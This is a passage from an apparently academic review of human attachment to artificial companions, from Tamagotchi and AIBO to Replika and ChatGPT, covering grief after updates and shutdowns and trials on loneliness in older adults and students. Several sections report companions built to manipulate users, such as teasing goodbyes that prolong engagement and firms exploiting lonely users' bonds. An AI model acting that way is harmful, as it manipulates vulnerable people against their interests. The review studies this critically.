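The missing evidence on the secure base matters because this part of attachment makes people more independent. A companion would be a secure base if, for example, a shy user felt able to go to a party after talking to it. It could meet the other three criteria even if the user stopped going out.

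Newer questionnaires have not filled this gap. Kasturiratna and Hartanto built a 15-item AI Attachment Scale over five studies with 1,259 people. The scale covers emotional closeness, the use of AI in place of human contact, and moral consideration for the AI, according to *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, a 2026 editorial. Emotional closeness includes comfort, so it overlaps with the safe haven. But replacing other people isn't part of Bowlby's idea, since a girl can be attached to her father without seeing less of her mother. Someone could therefore score high partly because they have few friends.

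### Toys that needed looking after

The Tamagotchi, which the Japanese company Bandai released in 1996, was an egg-shaped toy with three buttons and a crude picture of a pet on a tiny screen. It beeped when the pet was hungry or needed cleaning up after, and a neglected pet died. Children cried over dead Tamagotchis, some schools banned the toys, and fans set up graveyards for them online. In 2010, the publicity for Wilks's essay collection *Close Engagements with Artificial Companions* stated as a known fact that "people became emotionally dependent even on simple devices like the Tamagotchi".

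The anecdotes don't support a claim that strong. A child may cry because the pet is gone, because she feels guilty, or because she has lost a game she had played for two weeks. Many children also pressed the reset button and hatched another one. The Tamagotchi also reversed the roles in attachment theory, since the child was the caregiver and couldn't turn to the toy for protection. Bowlby treated the urge to give care as a separate system from the urge to seek it.

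Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology at MIT, thought the urge to give care made these toys so powerful. From the late 1990s she and her colleagues gave children Tamagotchis, talking Furbies, AIBOs and robotic baby dolls, then observed and interviewed the children. In her earlier studies, children had argued about whether a computer toy was alive based on what it could do or think. Children with the new toys talked more about feelings, such as whether the Furby loved or needed them. Turkle's group also took robotic dolls and a robotic seal into nursing homes, where some residents talked to them about people they had lost. One man spoke to his doll as if it were his former wife and went over what had gone wrong between them.

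Turkle taught with Weizenbaum in the 1970s, and she saw in this a version of what had troubled him about ELIZA. In *Authenticity in the age of digital companions*, Turkle (2007) recalls that the program's users did not seem to care whether anyone really understood their life stories, because telling the stories was meaningful enough.

Her fieldwork shows well how such a bond can feel to the person who has it, which a seven-point scale can't do. It is much weaker evidence of how common the bonds were or what effects the robots had. The residents had the researchers' company as well as the robots', and the man with the doll might have said the same things to a photograph.

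### What AIBO's owners wrote

Sony's robot dog AIBO went on sale in 1999 and cost far more than a toy. To find out what its owners thought of it, Friedman, Kahn and Hagman (2003), in *Hardware companions?*, analysed 6,438 messages that people had posted unprompted and sorted the ways participants talked about the robot. The messages came from three online forums, according to the University of Washington's *Researchers studying whether a robot dog is kids best friend* (2002).

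| What participants wrote about | Share |
|---|---|
| AIBO as a piece of technology | 75% |
| Mental states, such as wanting or feeling something | 60% |
| Social rapport with AIBO | 59% |
| Lifelike qualities | 49% |
| Moral standing, such as rights or deserving respect | Seldom |

If 75% wrote about AIBO as technology and 60% about its mental states, at least 35% must have done both. These people could discuss AIBO's battery and its mood without feeling any contradiction, much as Laura's users placed her somewhere between a computer and a person.

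The last row shows the limits of the relationship. An owner can leave an AIBO in a cupboard for a month without wronging it, whereas doing this to a living dog would be terrible. *Social and moral relationships with robotic others*, which draws on the forum study, argues that people respond to robots quickly and powerfully, but that the relationship is psychologically impoverished, perhaps fundamentally so, and especially in moral terms. That is partly a judgement about what a good relationship should contain. It doesn't mean the owners' feelings were weak, and a tired person may want a bond without duties.

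The forum study didn't test for attachment either. A person can write that AIBO is happy today without ever turning to it for comfort. Some of the 60% may have been speaking playfully, as people do when they say their car doesn't like the cold.

Better evidence about separation came when the robots began to wear out. Sony stopped making AIBO in 2006 and ended its repair service in 2014. A firm set up by former Sony engineers continued the repairs. Nobody made new parts, so the firm took parts from robots that owners had given up. Before the engineers dismantled these robots, a Buddhist temple held funerals for them, with incense, chanting and prayers for their souls.

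The AIBO funerals were popular with foreign newspapers, and the owners who took part probably did care about their robots. But Japan has long-standing memorial rites for dolls and even for broken sewing needles, so a funeral for a valued object is less strange there than it looks from abroad. The owners were also practical enough to let engineers take the robots apart afterwards. Nobody counted how many AIBOs were thrown away, so the funerals don't show how common this attachment was.

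An AIBO could keep running after Sony discontinued it, until something broke. Jibo, a talking household robot, could not run without its maker's servers. In 2019 it told its owners that it was being discontinued and did a last dance. LLM companions usually depend on a company's servers too, so thousands of people can lose theirs on the same day.

### The argument over one-way bonds

Matthias Scheutz, a roboticist at Tufts University, gave the best-known warning about such relationships in a 2012 essay. He pointed out that people grow fond even of a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that wasn't designed to be lovable. Scheutz argued that these bonds leave people open to exploitation because they are one-sided: the robot feels nothing for its owner. A company could build a robot that encourages the bond and then uses it, for instance to get the owner to buy things. The robot would not feel the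 guilt that might make a human friend stop.

One reply is that people often form one-way bonds and mostly come to no harm. Children love teddy bears. In the 1950s Donald Horton and Richard Wohl coined the term "parasocial interaction" for the sense of intimacy that viewers have with television performers who don't know they exist. Readers miss fictional characters when a series ends, but few people think readers need protection from novels. Pets are a less convincing example, because a dog does respond to its owner and can suffer from neglect.

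The reply counts against the idea that a bond is bad for you merely because it isn't returned. It does less to answer Scheutz's worry about exploitation. The company that runs a companion can learn that a particular user is lonely and change what the companion says to them. Nobody has that control over a teddy bear, and a novelist can't learn that one reader is lonely and revise the book to suit. The danger Scheutz described comes from someone else controlling the object of affection, and it would remain even if the machine loved its user back.

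Julian De Freitas, the Harvard Business School psychologist whose study is the main evidence on manipulative goodbyes, also starts from the ordinary bonds people form with pets, celebrities and objects. According to an article by Harvard's D3 Institute, he calls AI companions "hyper attachment objects" because they combine constant access and steady affirmation with little risk of rejection, a combination that a celebrity or a blanket doesn't offer. He doesn't think this makes attachment harmful in itself, since reliable support can do people good. He distinguishes secure attachment from a dysfunctional kind that leads to anxiety, and thinks the second can develop when a companion responds inconsistently, for example after an abrupt update. Attachment researchers say something similar about children whose parents are warm one day and distant the next.

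### Two updates and what users wrote afterwards

A test of this came in February 2023, when the makers of the Replika app abruptly removed erotic roleplay after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. The change also affected adult subscribers in other countries, some of whom experienced it as a romantic rejection. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced the models in ChatGPT with GPT-5, which users found colder and less flattering than GPT-4o, the model many of them had been talking to.

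De Freitas and his colleagues analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two products, written in the 30 days before and after each change. Boles (2026) reports the results in *Chatbot attachment issues*.

| | Replika, 2023 | ChatGPT, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | None; the change was abrupt | OpenAI advertised GPT-5 beforehand |
| Negative posts before the change | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the change | 38% | 33% |
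| Posts about attachment-related loss that also mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

Users of both products wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". This is more specific than a complaint about a worse product, and it's the best reason to think that some of them were grieving. The rise in negative posts is less informative, because almost any unpopular redesign makes forum users angrier, and Replika's subscribers had lost something they were paying for. A comparison with, for example, a photo editor's forum after a bad update would have helped to separate grief from anger about a worse product.

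The mental health figures are shares of the posts that already expressed loss, so they don't mean that a fifth of Replika's users were in crisis. The researchers counted terms such as "depressed", "suicide" and "can't cope", and people use "depressed" quite loosely. De Freitas notes that the study captured only language, not clinical assessments, and that Reddit users are self-selected. Even so, a company that changes a companion for millions of people should expect a few of them to be in danger.

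The smaller rise on the ChatGPT forum might mean that advance warning helps, but it might equally be because most people don't use ChatGPT as a partner, which is Boles's explanation.

Both changes also had defensible reasons. Replika's makers were responding to a regulator that wanted to protect children, and many safety researchers had asked for a less flattering model. Measures meant to protect users can therefore hurt some of them, at least for a while, possibly those who relied most on the old behaviour.

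OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days of the protests, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. By then, the company said, only 0.1% of users chose the model on a given day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that was still several hundred thousand people, and some of them campaigned publicly to keep it. Those who remained had had six months to switch, so they were probably the most attached. The posts that De Freitas and his colleagues studied end months before this second removal.

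### When the whole service closes

When the companion app Soulmate closed in 2023, its characters disappeared altogether, whereas an update leaves users with something to complain to. Jaime Banks, a communication researcher, obtained ethical approval from her university within about a day so that she could reach users during the closure. Dozens responded to her post on their forum. She told Scientific American that they expressed deep grief and knew the chatbot was not a person. She summarised their attitude as "even if it's not real, my feelings about the connection are".

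Many participants had first subscribed after a loss or a period of isolation, and some described themselves as introverted or autistic. Collecting their accounts quickly was a strength of the study, because people's memories of how they felt change quickly. But users who deleted the app without much distress had little reason to answer a stranger's request for their experiences.

The wider research has the same problem. In *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues (2026) searched four databases and found 14 studies of how people react when a companion changes or disappears. The studies describe sadness, crying, insomnia and isolation, and some users accused developers of murder. Because the reviewers excluded 65 papers that weren't about emotional dependence or grief, their review can show what grief over a companion looks like but not how often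 people feel it.

Half of the 14 studies were purely qualitative, and most reports of anxiety or withdrawal came from what people wrote online rather than from clinical tests. Alcívar Ponce and colleagues state that the evidence shows associations, not causes. They still use the term "disenfranchised grief", meaning grief that other people don't recognise as legitimate, and the interviews and posts are useful for understanding it. Someone whose Replika no longer knows them may be laughed at rather than given the cards and time off work that follow a husband's death, and this can make an ordinary loss harder to bear.

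Some people coped by trying to restore the old personality with carefully written prompts. Others copied their chat histories and used them to recreate the character on another service. This suggests that they were attached to that particular companion and would not have accepted a similar chatbot with a different personality. Still others set themselves time limits, uninstalled the app or went back to spending time with people.

 

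The 2026 editorial on irreplaceable AI suggests that difficulty adapting to the loss of one specific relationship might predict lasting distress better than general dependence on AI does. It proposes the name "AI attachment dysregulation" for this difficulty, but presents it as a hypothesis to test, not as an established syndrome.

### Is it attachment, dependence or addiction?

Researchers have been quick to describe this attachment in clinical terms. In relationships between people, emotional dependence can involve compulsive behaviour and the loss of other support. Alcívar Ponce and colleagues note that the available evidence does not establish this pattern as a clinical disorder among users of AI companions.

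Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, had already questioned whether "ChatGPT addiction" was a useful idea. They mainly objected that there was too little evidence of people suffering negative consequences or becoming unable to function. Someone who uses ChatGPT for six hours a day may be using it for work.

The questionnaires make this confusion worse. Many are smartphone or internet addiction scales reworded to be about chatbots. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that questions about craving or withdrawal can mix up emotional and functional dependence. A programmer who panics when the service goes down an hour before a deadline might score much like a man who can't face the evening without his companion. Other scales presented as measures of dependence have questions about closeness but none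 about losing control.

*Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, another 2026 review, found that researchers draw on both addiction and attachment theory, and noted that no official diagnosis of chatbot addiction exists. The two theories can lead to opposite interpretations of the same behaviour. Missing an absent companion is a withdrawal symptom if the user is addicted, but attachment theory predicts it in any close bond, including a healthy one.

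The criteria for problematic use that Namvarpour and colleagues cite are a sensible way to distinguish attachment from dependence, because they are based on lost control, harm or abandoned activities rather than on how much someone misses the companion. By this standard, the Soulmate users' grief shows that the app mattered to them, but not that they were dependent on it.

None of this rules out addiction to companions. Most of the studies so far could not properly detect it, and Kirk and colleagues did find some warning signs in their month-long trial. Researchers could learn more from a planned closure by asking users beforehand whether the companion comforts them and makes them bolder in the rest of their lives, and whether they have tried and failed to cut down. They could then follow everyone for six months after the shutdown, including the people who didn't mind it.

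### How to end a service

Companies can treat the end of the bond with more care without first settling what to call it. Alcívar Ponce and colleagues suggest that companies give notice of major changes, be clear about what the product can't promise, and let users export their conversations. *What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?*, a summary of a paper based mainly on Reddit posts, also suggests gradual "sunset modes" and a review of the likely psychological impact before each big update. Nobody has tested these suggestions on users yet.

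Some of the suggestions conflict. The same paper recommends that companies help people move on instead of repeatedly trying to resurrect an old chatbot, but a readable export gives users what they need to do that. Exports still seem worth having, because the conversations are part of people's lives and some will want to keep them as they would keep letters. Advance notice of a shutdown lets people say goodbye, but it also gives them time to dread the end.

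A few companies have tried something like this. Before Character.AI withdrew open-ended chat from users under 18 in late 2025, it capped their time at two hours a day and lowered the cap over several weeks. The maker of Moxie, a talking robot for children, ran out of money in 2024 and later released software that let parents with technical skills keep the robot working without the company's servers.

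*What is Real About Human-AI Relationships?*, from the Annenberg School for Communication, describes how the researcher Rocha read several years of posts on the Replika forum and found people discussing how to guide their companions through a system update. With little help from Replika's makers, these users were looking after their companions as children had looked after their Tamagotchis. A company that is about to fail may not have the staff or money to do much better, so companies would need to arrange the notice, the exports and any replacement software while they are still financially sound.

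## Companions for older and lonely people

Losing a companion is probably hardest for people who have almost no one else to talk to. They are also the people a companion might help most, and researchers have been building agents for isolated older adults since the early 2000s. Most of the builders hoped that an agent would supplement human contact, providing some company on evenings when nobody called while friends and family visited as often as before. Critics feared that it would replace human contact, because users might stop making the effort to see other people, or relatives might visit less if they thought the older person already had company.

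*Attitudes of Arab Family Caregivers in Israel Toward Robot-Delivered Care* cites evidence that companion robots may make older people less lonely, but also that robots that do housework or carry video calls may lead to fewer family visits. The caregivers in the study gave the risk of loneliness as one reason not to use robots for elder care.

Researchers can't decide between the two hypotheses with a loneliness questionnaire alone. According to *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, a report on a Japanese trial, people feel lonely when the relationships they have differ from the ones they want. A companion could close that gap by keeping someone company, by helping them meet people, or by making them care less about meeting people. Their score would improve in all three cases, though in the first and third they might end up seeing nobody. To test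 for replacement, researchers also have to measure how much time people spend with other people.

### A companion for old photographs

Wilks led COMPANIONS, a European project with 15 sites and a budget of 13 million euros over four years. Wilks's *Artificial Companions as dialogue agents* describes one of the project's first two prototypes, the Senior Companion, which talked with older people about their photographs. It asked who was in a picture and where the picture came from, in the hope that the answers would lead to memories.

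The software picked out useful pieces of information without trying to work out the grammar of every sentence, and stored them as simple statements that it could combine. For example, if Tom is the user's son and Zoe is Tom's daughter, a program of this kind can infer that Zoe is the user's granddaughter. The Senior Companion took some initial information about people from photo collections on Facebook, and used Wikipedia to find something to say about places. Wilks wanted it eventually to assemble a coherent story of the user's life, but says the project had not yet achieved this.

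An earlier experiment suggests that older people will tell stories to a machine. GrandChair, which Bickmore and colleagues describe, showed an animated six-year-old who listened to grandmothers and encouraged them to go on. Fifteen women aged 55 to 65 told the character more and longer stories than they told in response to written prompts. They all spoke to it as they would to a six-year-old child.

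The Senior Companion seems to have had no comparable trial, and certainly none that showed whether it made anyone less lonely. The project's researchers did test similar ideas in simulation. In *Scenarios for Companions*, Benyon and Mival mention Wizard of Oz studies in which over forty people used PhotoPal, another companion for photographs. These studies could test only the idea, not working software.

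In an earlier project on technology for older people, Benyon and Mival took an AIBO robot dog to a retirement and day care centre in Scotland and held two discussion groups with people aged 64 to 93. The dog wandered about the room, but the participants commented very little on its behaviour. They wanted to know what it could do for them, and would have preferred a robot that made tea and did the ironing. They rejected the idea of an artificial companion outright, but warmed to it when the researchers suggested that a companion could play games.

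One of them, Andrew, came back to play chess with AIBO while a hidden researcher spoke through it. During the game, the dog walked across the board and announced that it was going to beat him. Andrew talked to the dog throughout, and liked it to take the initiative because it then felt like "a bit more than a lump of plastic". This was only one man playing one game, but it suggests that some older people want a companion to do things with more than one to confide in.

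In October 2007, researchers and philosophers met at the Oxford Internet Institute to discuss what artificial companions might do to society. Many of their arguments appeared in Wilks's collection *Close Engagements with Artificial Companions*. The contributors disagreed about how close people should get to these machines. David Levy expected people to fall in love with them. Joanna Bryson, in a chapter with the deliberately provocative title "Robots should be slaves", argued that robots should remain tools that people own, partly because time and concern spent on a machine are not available for other people. Margaret Boden thought a machine might manage conversation but doubted that it could be a confidant. Others, including Aaron Sloman, thought a useful companion would be much harder to build than enthusiasts supposed. There was not enough evidence to settle whether companions would reduce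 the time people spent with each other, because almost nobody had lived with one.

### Two months with Laura

The trial of Laura in Boston homes was one of the few exceptions. Its 21 participants had an average age of 74, and eight of them had never used a computer. The ten people in Laura's group were given a machine for a daily conversation of five to ten minutes. They only had to switch it on and press large buttons on its touch screen.

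Each week, people in Laura's group increased their walking by an estimated 411 steps a day, compared with 84 in the control group. Over eight weeks, that would add up to about 3,300 extra steps a day for Laura's group and 700 for the control group. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.004), although only a few people contributed to it.

Bickmore and colleagues also asked Laura's users to rate their relationship with her from 1 (stranger) to 7 (close friend). The average was 6.8. They rated their liking for her at 6.3 and their trust at 6.4. The usage logs make these scores less impressive. The ten people had 211 conversations, about a third as many as if everyone had talked to Laura every day. Typically they talked to her daily in the first week and once or twice a week by the end. One person never switched the computer on after the training session but told the researchers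 she had been using it. Others may also have wanted to please the researchers, which could have inflated the ratings.

Loneliness fell significantly in the control group but not among Laura's users, and the two groups did not differ significantly at the end (p = 0.12). These results do not show that Laura kept people lonely, because the control group's statistic corresponds to only eight people, and a change can easily be significant in one small group but not in another by chance.

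The researchers suggested that people in the control group might have walked slightly more and met others on the way. But Laura's group walked much more and their loneliness barely changed, which the researchers acknowledged they couldn't explain. A more convincing reason for the lack of benefit is that only six of the 21 participants lived alone. The others lived with a spouse or in multigenerational households, so they may not have been very lonely to begin with.

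The interviews contain some evidence that Laura supplemented human contact by giving women something to talk about with other people. One woman talked to Laura while her granddaughter watched. Another brought friends upstairs to see the character, and afterwards one of them kept asking, "Did you talk to Laura last night?" Nobody counted visits or phone calls, so the trial can't show whether this was typical.

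The same ten people had near-perfect relationship scores and unchanged loneliness scores. This is also a reason to measure loneliness separately from the relationship, since users can regard an agent as a close friend and still miss having people around.

### Agents and robots at home

The Laura agent was designed to get people walking. Bickmore and his colleagues later built an on-screen agent mainly to keep isolated older adults company. Laura Vardoulakis and others first tested it with a person operating it remotely. Lazlo Ring then led a pilot study that placed an automatic version in the homes of 14 older adults for a week. In some cases the agent waited for people to start a conversation, and in others a motion sensor prompted it to speak when someone came near. Candace Sidner led a larger study that compared an on-screen agent with a robot.

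The table gives the results of these and some newer studies. Most of the figures come from two reviews, *Interventions that have potential to help older adults living with social frailty* and *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness*.

| Companion | People | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-screen agent with a remote operator (Vardoulakis, 2012) | 12 | None reported | Participants described feeling companionship |
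| Automatic on-screen agent, one week (Ring, 2015) | 14, or 12 in the review | An agent that started conversations or one that waited | Less loneliness, with a better result when the agent started conversations |
| On-screen agent or robot, 30 days (Sidner, 2018) | 44 | Each other | No difference in working alliance |
| AI care robot, two months | 60 people living alone | No robot | Loneliness, isolation and depression improved with the robot |
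| LOVOT, a robot pet | 15 single people | None | Less loneliness over time |

Ring, Barry and colleagues (2013), in *Addressing loneliness and isolation in older adults*, call their pilot study exploratory, which is fair because it lasted a week and had 14 participants. The result makes sense, since someone who feels low may not switch a companion on, just as they may not phone a friend. Andrew had also liked a robot that spoke first. But an agent that speaks whenever someone enters the room will produce more conversation whether or not the person wants it.

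*Designing social robots for older adults* reports that Sidner's participants preferred the robot to the on-screen agent and trusted it more, even though their working alliance with it was no stronger. In interviews, they said that having the agent or robot helped them cope. These accounts are encouraging, but they don't measure loneliness.

The most promising result comes from the study of 60 people who lived alone. The study had a comparison group, lasted as long as the Laura trial and was nearly three times the size. Participants said the robot gave them emotional company and restored some routine to their days. The routine may be a real benefit, although a neighbour's daily visit or a regular radio programme could also provide it. Both groups also knew whether they had received something new.

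LOVOT's owners had no control group, so their improvement might have come from the researchers' attention or the time of year. The largest study in the first review gave animatronic pets to 216 people and found a significant fall in loneliness. The review lists it as quasi-experimental, which usually means that the researchers didn't assign people to groups at random. (It applies the same label to the Laura trial, which did, so its labels aren't entirely reliable.)

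Older people themselves have also worried that robots could replace human contact. The second review describes a study in which 17 people in London and eight patients with mild cognitive impairment in Osaka discussed a companion robot that used a language model. They saw its potential for company, but they worried about replacement, privacy and delays in its replies.

### The robot seal and the robot dog

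Some of the best-known evidence comes from care homes, where staff or researchers brought robot pets to residents. Paro is a fluffy, heated robot shaped like a baby harp seal. *Effects of Emotional Expressiveness of a Female Digital Human on Loneliness* summarises earlier research as showing that Paro makes older people less lonely and can lower their pulse and blood pressure. AIBO, a robot dog, has also done well. Banks and colleagues compared it with a living dog in one of three randomised trials of robots in care facilities that the Japanese report discusses. *Effectiveness of Technology Interventions in Addressing Social Isolation, Connectedness, and Loneliness*, a 2022 overview of reviews, says that some studies found robot pets as helpful as therapy with real animals.

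These findings support the claim that regular sessions with a robot pet can ease loneliness in a care home, but they are much weaker evidence about what the robot's intelligence adds. In an early study by Wada and colleagues, groups of nursing home residents spent time with a robot seal four days a week for three weeks. The researchers found no significant differences between this seal and an otherwise identical one that could do much less. In another study, people with severe dementia received an AIBO, an AIBO in clothes or a stuffed toy dog. They interacted most with the stuffed toy, but the difference wasn't significant.

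If a simple seal works about as well as a more advanced one, the benefit may come from stroking something soft, or from sitting in a circle with other residents and passing it around. Group sessions with the robot increase contact between people almost by definition. Success in a care home may therefore not carry over to the very different situation of a person talking to a companion alone in a bedroom.

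*Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety*, a 2026 analysis that combined studies of older people without cognitive impairment, found hints that robots reduce loneliness somewhat more than agents without a physical body. The comparison was exploratory, and the robots may have differed from the other agents in many ways besides having a body. The same review describes a study of a voice assistant in which lonelier people were more likely to greet the device as they would a person, and those who did became less lonely later. Treating the device as company may have helped, or the people who greeted it may have been friendlier in general and about to make friends anyway.

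The 2022 overview mentions older people who felt embarrassed talking to a virtual pet, though poor sound and slow replies may have made their embarrassment worse.

### What newer companions do to loneliness

Language models have made much larger studies possible, mostly with younger people. The most favourable results come from short experiments. Khazanah Research Institute's *AI Companionship I* cites evidence that an AI companion can relieve loneliness about as well as another person. Short experiments led by De Freitas, who also studied the manipulative goodbyes, show that talking to a companion can make someone feel less lonely for the moment.

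PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes similar relief in a study by Xinyuan Lu and Wan Guo, but notes that participants may have reported what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. This is hard to avoid when people know the study is about a friendly chatbot and are then asked how lonely they are.

A two-week experiment at the University of British Columbia had a less favourable result. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that researchers randomly assigned 296 first-year students to text another first-year student, chat with a supportive AI friend named Sam, or write one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted another person became less lonely. Chatting with Sam was no better than journaling at easing loneliness, although students were in a less negative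 mood after chatting than after writing.

The chatbot Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to respond with empathy to a person. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, thinks the missing part may be giving support, which makes people feel that they matter. If Li is right, a robot seal that seems to enjoy being stroked might do better than a chatbot that only listens. The hint that robots work somewhat better fits this idea, but it could also have a simpler explanation, which is that people like touching something warm.

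Texting a fellow student might also work because a stranger in the same year at the same university can become a real friend, someone to meet for coffee. The experiment therefore set a high standard by comparing a chatbot with a possible new friendship. It is still a fair test of whether a chatbot can replace human company, and the chatbot did not replace it for these students.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* comes closer to testing whether a companion harms people's other relationships. For three weeks, 183 people either chatted with Replika or played word games. Replika had no significant overall effect on their social health or relationships. People who saw the chatbot as more human reported larger effects on their dealings with family and friends, so the average may hide different reactions. A trial of this size could also miss a modest effect, and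 three weeks is a short time for a friendship to weaken.

The four-week trial of ChatGPT by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI was much larger, with 981 participants. The researchers varied the voice and asked some participants to discuss personal matters, others to discuss impersonal ones, and the rest to talk about whatever they liked. They measured loneliness and how much participants socialised with other people. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (March 2025) reported that voice was associated with better well-being when people used it briefly and worse well-being when they used it for long periods each day.

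The researchers later revised their analysis and found no significant effects of the voice or the type of conversation they had assigned. People who chose to use the chatbot more still had worse outcomes, whichever version they had. This doesn't establish that heavier use caused the worse outcomes, because the researchers randomly assigned the version but not the number of minutes, and people may well talk to ChatGPT more when they are lonely. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT made people lonelier than not using it.

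### A year of chatbot use

Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn ran the twelve-month study that Hedrih describes. Adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia took part, with 2,149 answering at least one of four surveys and 979 answering all four. At each survey, between 26% and 30% said they had recently used chatbots for social purposes, which included asking for advice about life decisions as well as seeking company.

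The results suggested that emotional isolation and chatbot use reinforced each other. People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and those whose use increased tended to feel more isolated at the next survey.

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn report that chatbot use predicted greater emotional isolation when they measured isolation with a single question. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still turned to chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. The broader measure did pick up the effect of a breakup, so it could detect a major change in someone's social life. If chatbots reduced people's connections over the study's four-month periods, they probably did so by much less than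 a breakup does. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and warn against strong conclusions.

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) resurveyed 439 of their 1,182 original Character.AI users about a year later and asked how much time they spent with others. Those who were using chatbots more intensively, more for companionship or for more personal conversations spent less time with other people in person. Those who spent less time with people had lower well-being.

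This is what the replacement hypothesis predicts, and Zhang and colleagues interpret it that way. But they measured chatbot use and time with other people in the same follow-up survey, so they can't tell which came first. Someone whose friends have moved away, for example, has more time to use Character.AI. The estimated effect was also very small. If one person's use was more intensive than another's by one standard deviation, a fairly large difference, their well-being score would be about 0.02 standard deviations lower through reduced time with people. In addition, 63% of the original participants did not return for the second survey, and the researchers' statistical adjustment can't fully recover the missing answers.

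### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the studies compared, how long they lasted, and who decided that people should use a chatbot.

| Study | Time | Compared with | Who chose the chatbot | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short experiments | Usually one conversation | Another activity or a person | Researchers | Fell for the moment |
| UBC | Two weeks | A journal or a fellow student | Researchers | No better than a journal, worse than a student |
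| Replika trial | Three weeks | Word games | Researchers | No significant effect on social health |
| ChatGPT trial | Four weeks | Other versions of ChatGPT | Researchers, but people chose how much to use it | No effect of version; heavy users did worse |
| Folk and Dunn | Twelve months | The same people at other times | Users | Rose after use increased, on one of two measures |

A companion can relieve loneliness for an hour without changing how lonely someone is in general. The students who chatted with Sam had better moods, but their loneliness did not decrease. Stanford HAI reports that Zhang calls AI companionship a "social snack", which satisfies people briefly but lacks what they need in the long run. The comparison also implies that AI companionship makes people want human company less, which is unproven. Sam's users did not become lonelier over the two weeks. A year of use may have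 a different effect, but the year-long studies can't separate the effects of use from the reasons people started.

The hypothesis a study can test depends on what it compares the companion with. A companion that does worse than a person is a poor replacement for one, but it may still be a useful supplement, because most lonely people outside a study aren't paired with a willing partner. For someone who would otherwise watch television alone, television is the fairer comparison. The trial of older people living alone compared having a robot with not having one, and found a benefit. The Laura trial made a similar comparison, mostly with people who had company at home, and found no benefit.

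People who choose a companion are often lonelier to begin with than people who receive one from a researcher, so surveys of users make the product look harmful even if it isn't. Experiments avoid this problem, but many of their participants would never have downloaded a companion app. If companions harm only a minority who use them for hours every day, an experiment that asks for five minutes a day could easily miss the harm.

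Brief use seems to supplement human contact for most people, or at least not to reduce it noticeably. It is more plausible that chatbots replace human contact for heavy users, but nobody has yet shown that the chatbot use came before the loss of contact. Older people with few visitors are a separate case. Elizabeth Dunn, who worked on both the student experiment and the year-long survey, told UBC that companions might be valuable for more isolated people, such as elderly adults, because students have many chances to meet others. The study of 60 people living alone partly supports this.

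Designers can also make an agent more likely to bring people together. *Designing social robots for older adults* proposes robots that put older people in closer touch with family, friends and staff, and some robots have reduced loneliness by providing video calls. But the calls could also replace visits, for example if a son who calls every evening no longer feels he needs to come on Sundays.

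## Using the findings to assess the risks of LLM companions

Laura talked mostly about walking and the robot seal didn't talk at all, so we may learn little from their effects on loneliness about a companion that will discuss anything at any hour. The same doubt applies to all the older findings. Some describe how people respond to almost anything that talks to them, but others may depend on details of the original study, such as a menu of replies, a helpful experimenter or the fact that it was run in 2003.

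### Deciding whether an old finding transfers

A useful first step is to restate the finding about Laura as a claim that covers other agents too. Some of Laura's users were sorry to lose her. The broader claim is that people become attached to an agent they talk to every day, and a study could show that this is wrong.

A finding about an older agent applies to a new product only if the product shares whatever caused the original effect. Users tired of Laura because they could predict her lines, a cause that language models have partly removed. The next step is to list the features that have changed and ask whether each would strengthen or weaken the effect. Varied wording should delay boredom, but constant availability might bring it on sooner, because someone could have a month's worth of Laura-length conversations in a weekend.

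This kind of reasoning can easily go wrong, so it matters most whether anyone has tested the claim with a language model. The month-long British trial tested the claim about boredom. Boredom probably still limits use, but nobody knows whether it does so as strongly as it did with Laura.

The table applies these steps to the main findings. A finding counts as supported if researchers found the same thing with language models, either in a controlled study or by observing what users did. It is supported in direction only if the newer evidence agrees but leaves the size or cause of the effect open. It is contradicted if a direct test found the opposite.

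| Process | Older claim | What has changed | Evidence from newer systems | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social response | People respond socially to a machine they know is a machine | Richer language should strengthen this; familiarity may weaken it | Many people politely excused themselves to a companion that tried to keep them talking | Supported |
| Relational behaviour | Friendliness makes people feel closer to an agent without making it more useful | Friendliness can now adapt to each user | A trial with 2,028 people found this pattern | Supported |
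| Trust | Trust built up over time makes people easier to influence | Fluent answers and flattery should strengthen this | One flattering conversation made people surer that they were right, but nobody varied how much trust had built up | Supported in direction only |
| Disclosure | People confide sensitive facts in machines | Open input should strengthen this | Donated chats contain suicidal thoughts, drug use and childhood trauma | Supported |
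| Disclosure | People reveal more if they believe no human is involved | Companies now store the conversations | People revealed more to a chatbot they believed was human | Contradicted |
| Engagement | Users lose interest in a repetitive agent | New wording should weaken this | Friendly models lost appeal within a month | Supported in direction only |
| Engagement | A feature can increase use without increasing benefit | Companies may earn more when people stay longer | A teasing goodbye kept people talking without raising expected enjoyment | Supported |
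| Withdrawal | People miss an agent when it goes | Memory and constant availability should strengthen this | Users described grief in posts and interviews, mostly in self-selected groups | Supported in direction only |
| Withdrawal | Weaning people off gradually makes the end easier | Users can switch to a rival service | No trial has compared gradual and sudden endings | Untested |
| Loneliness | An agent can make isolated older people less lonely | Better conversation should help; losing a robot body or group sessions may not | A care robot helped people living alone, but a chatbot did not make students less lonely | Supported in direction only |

 

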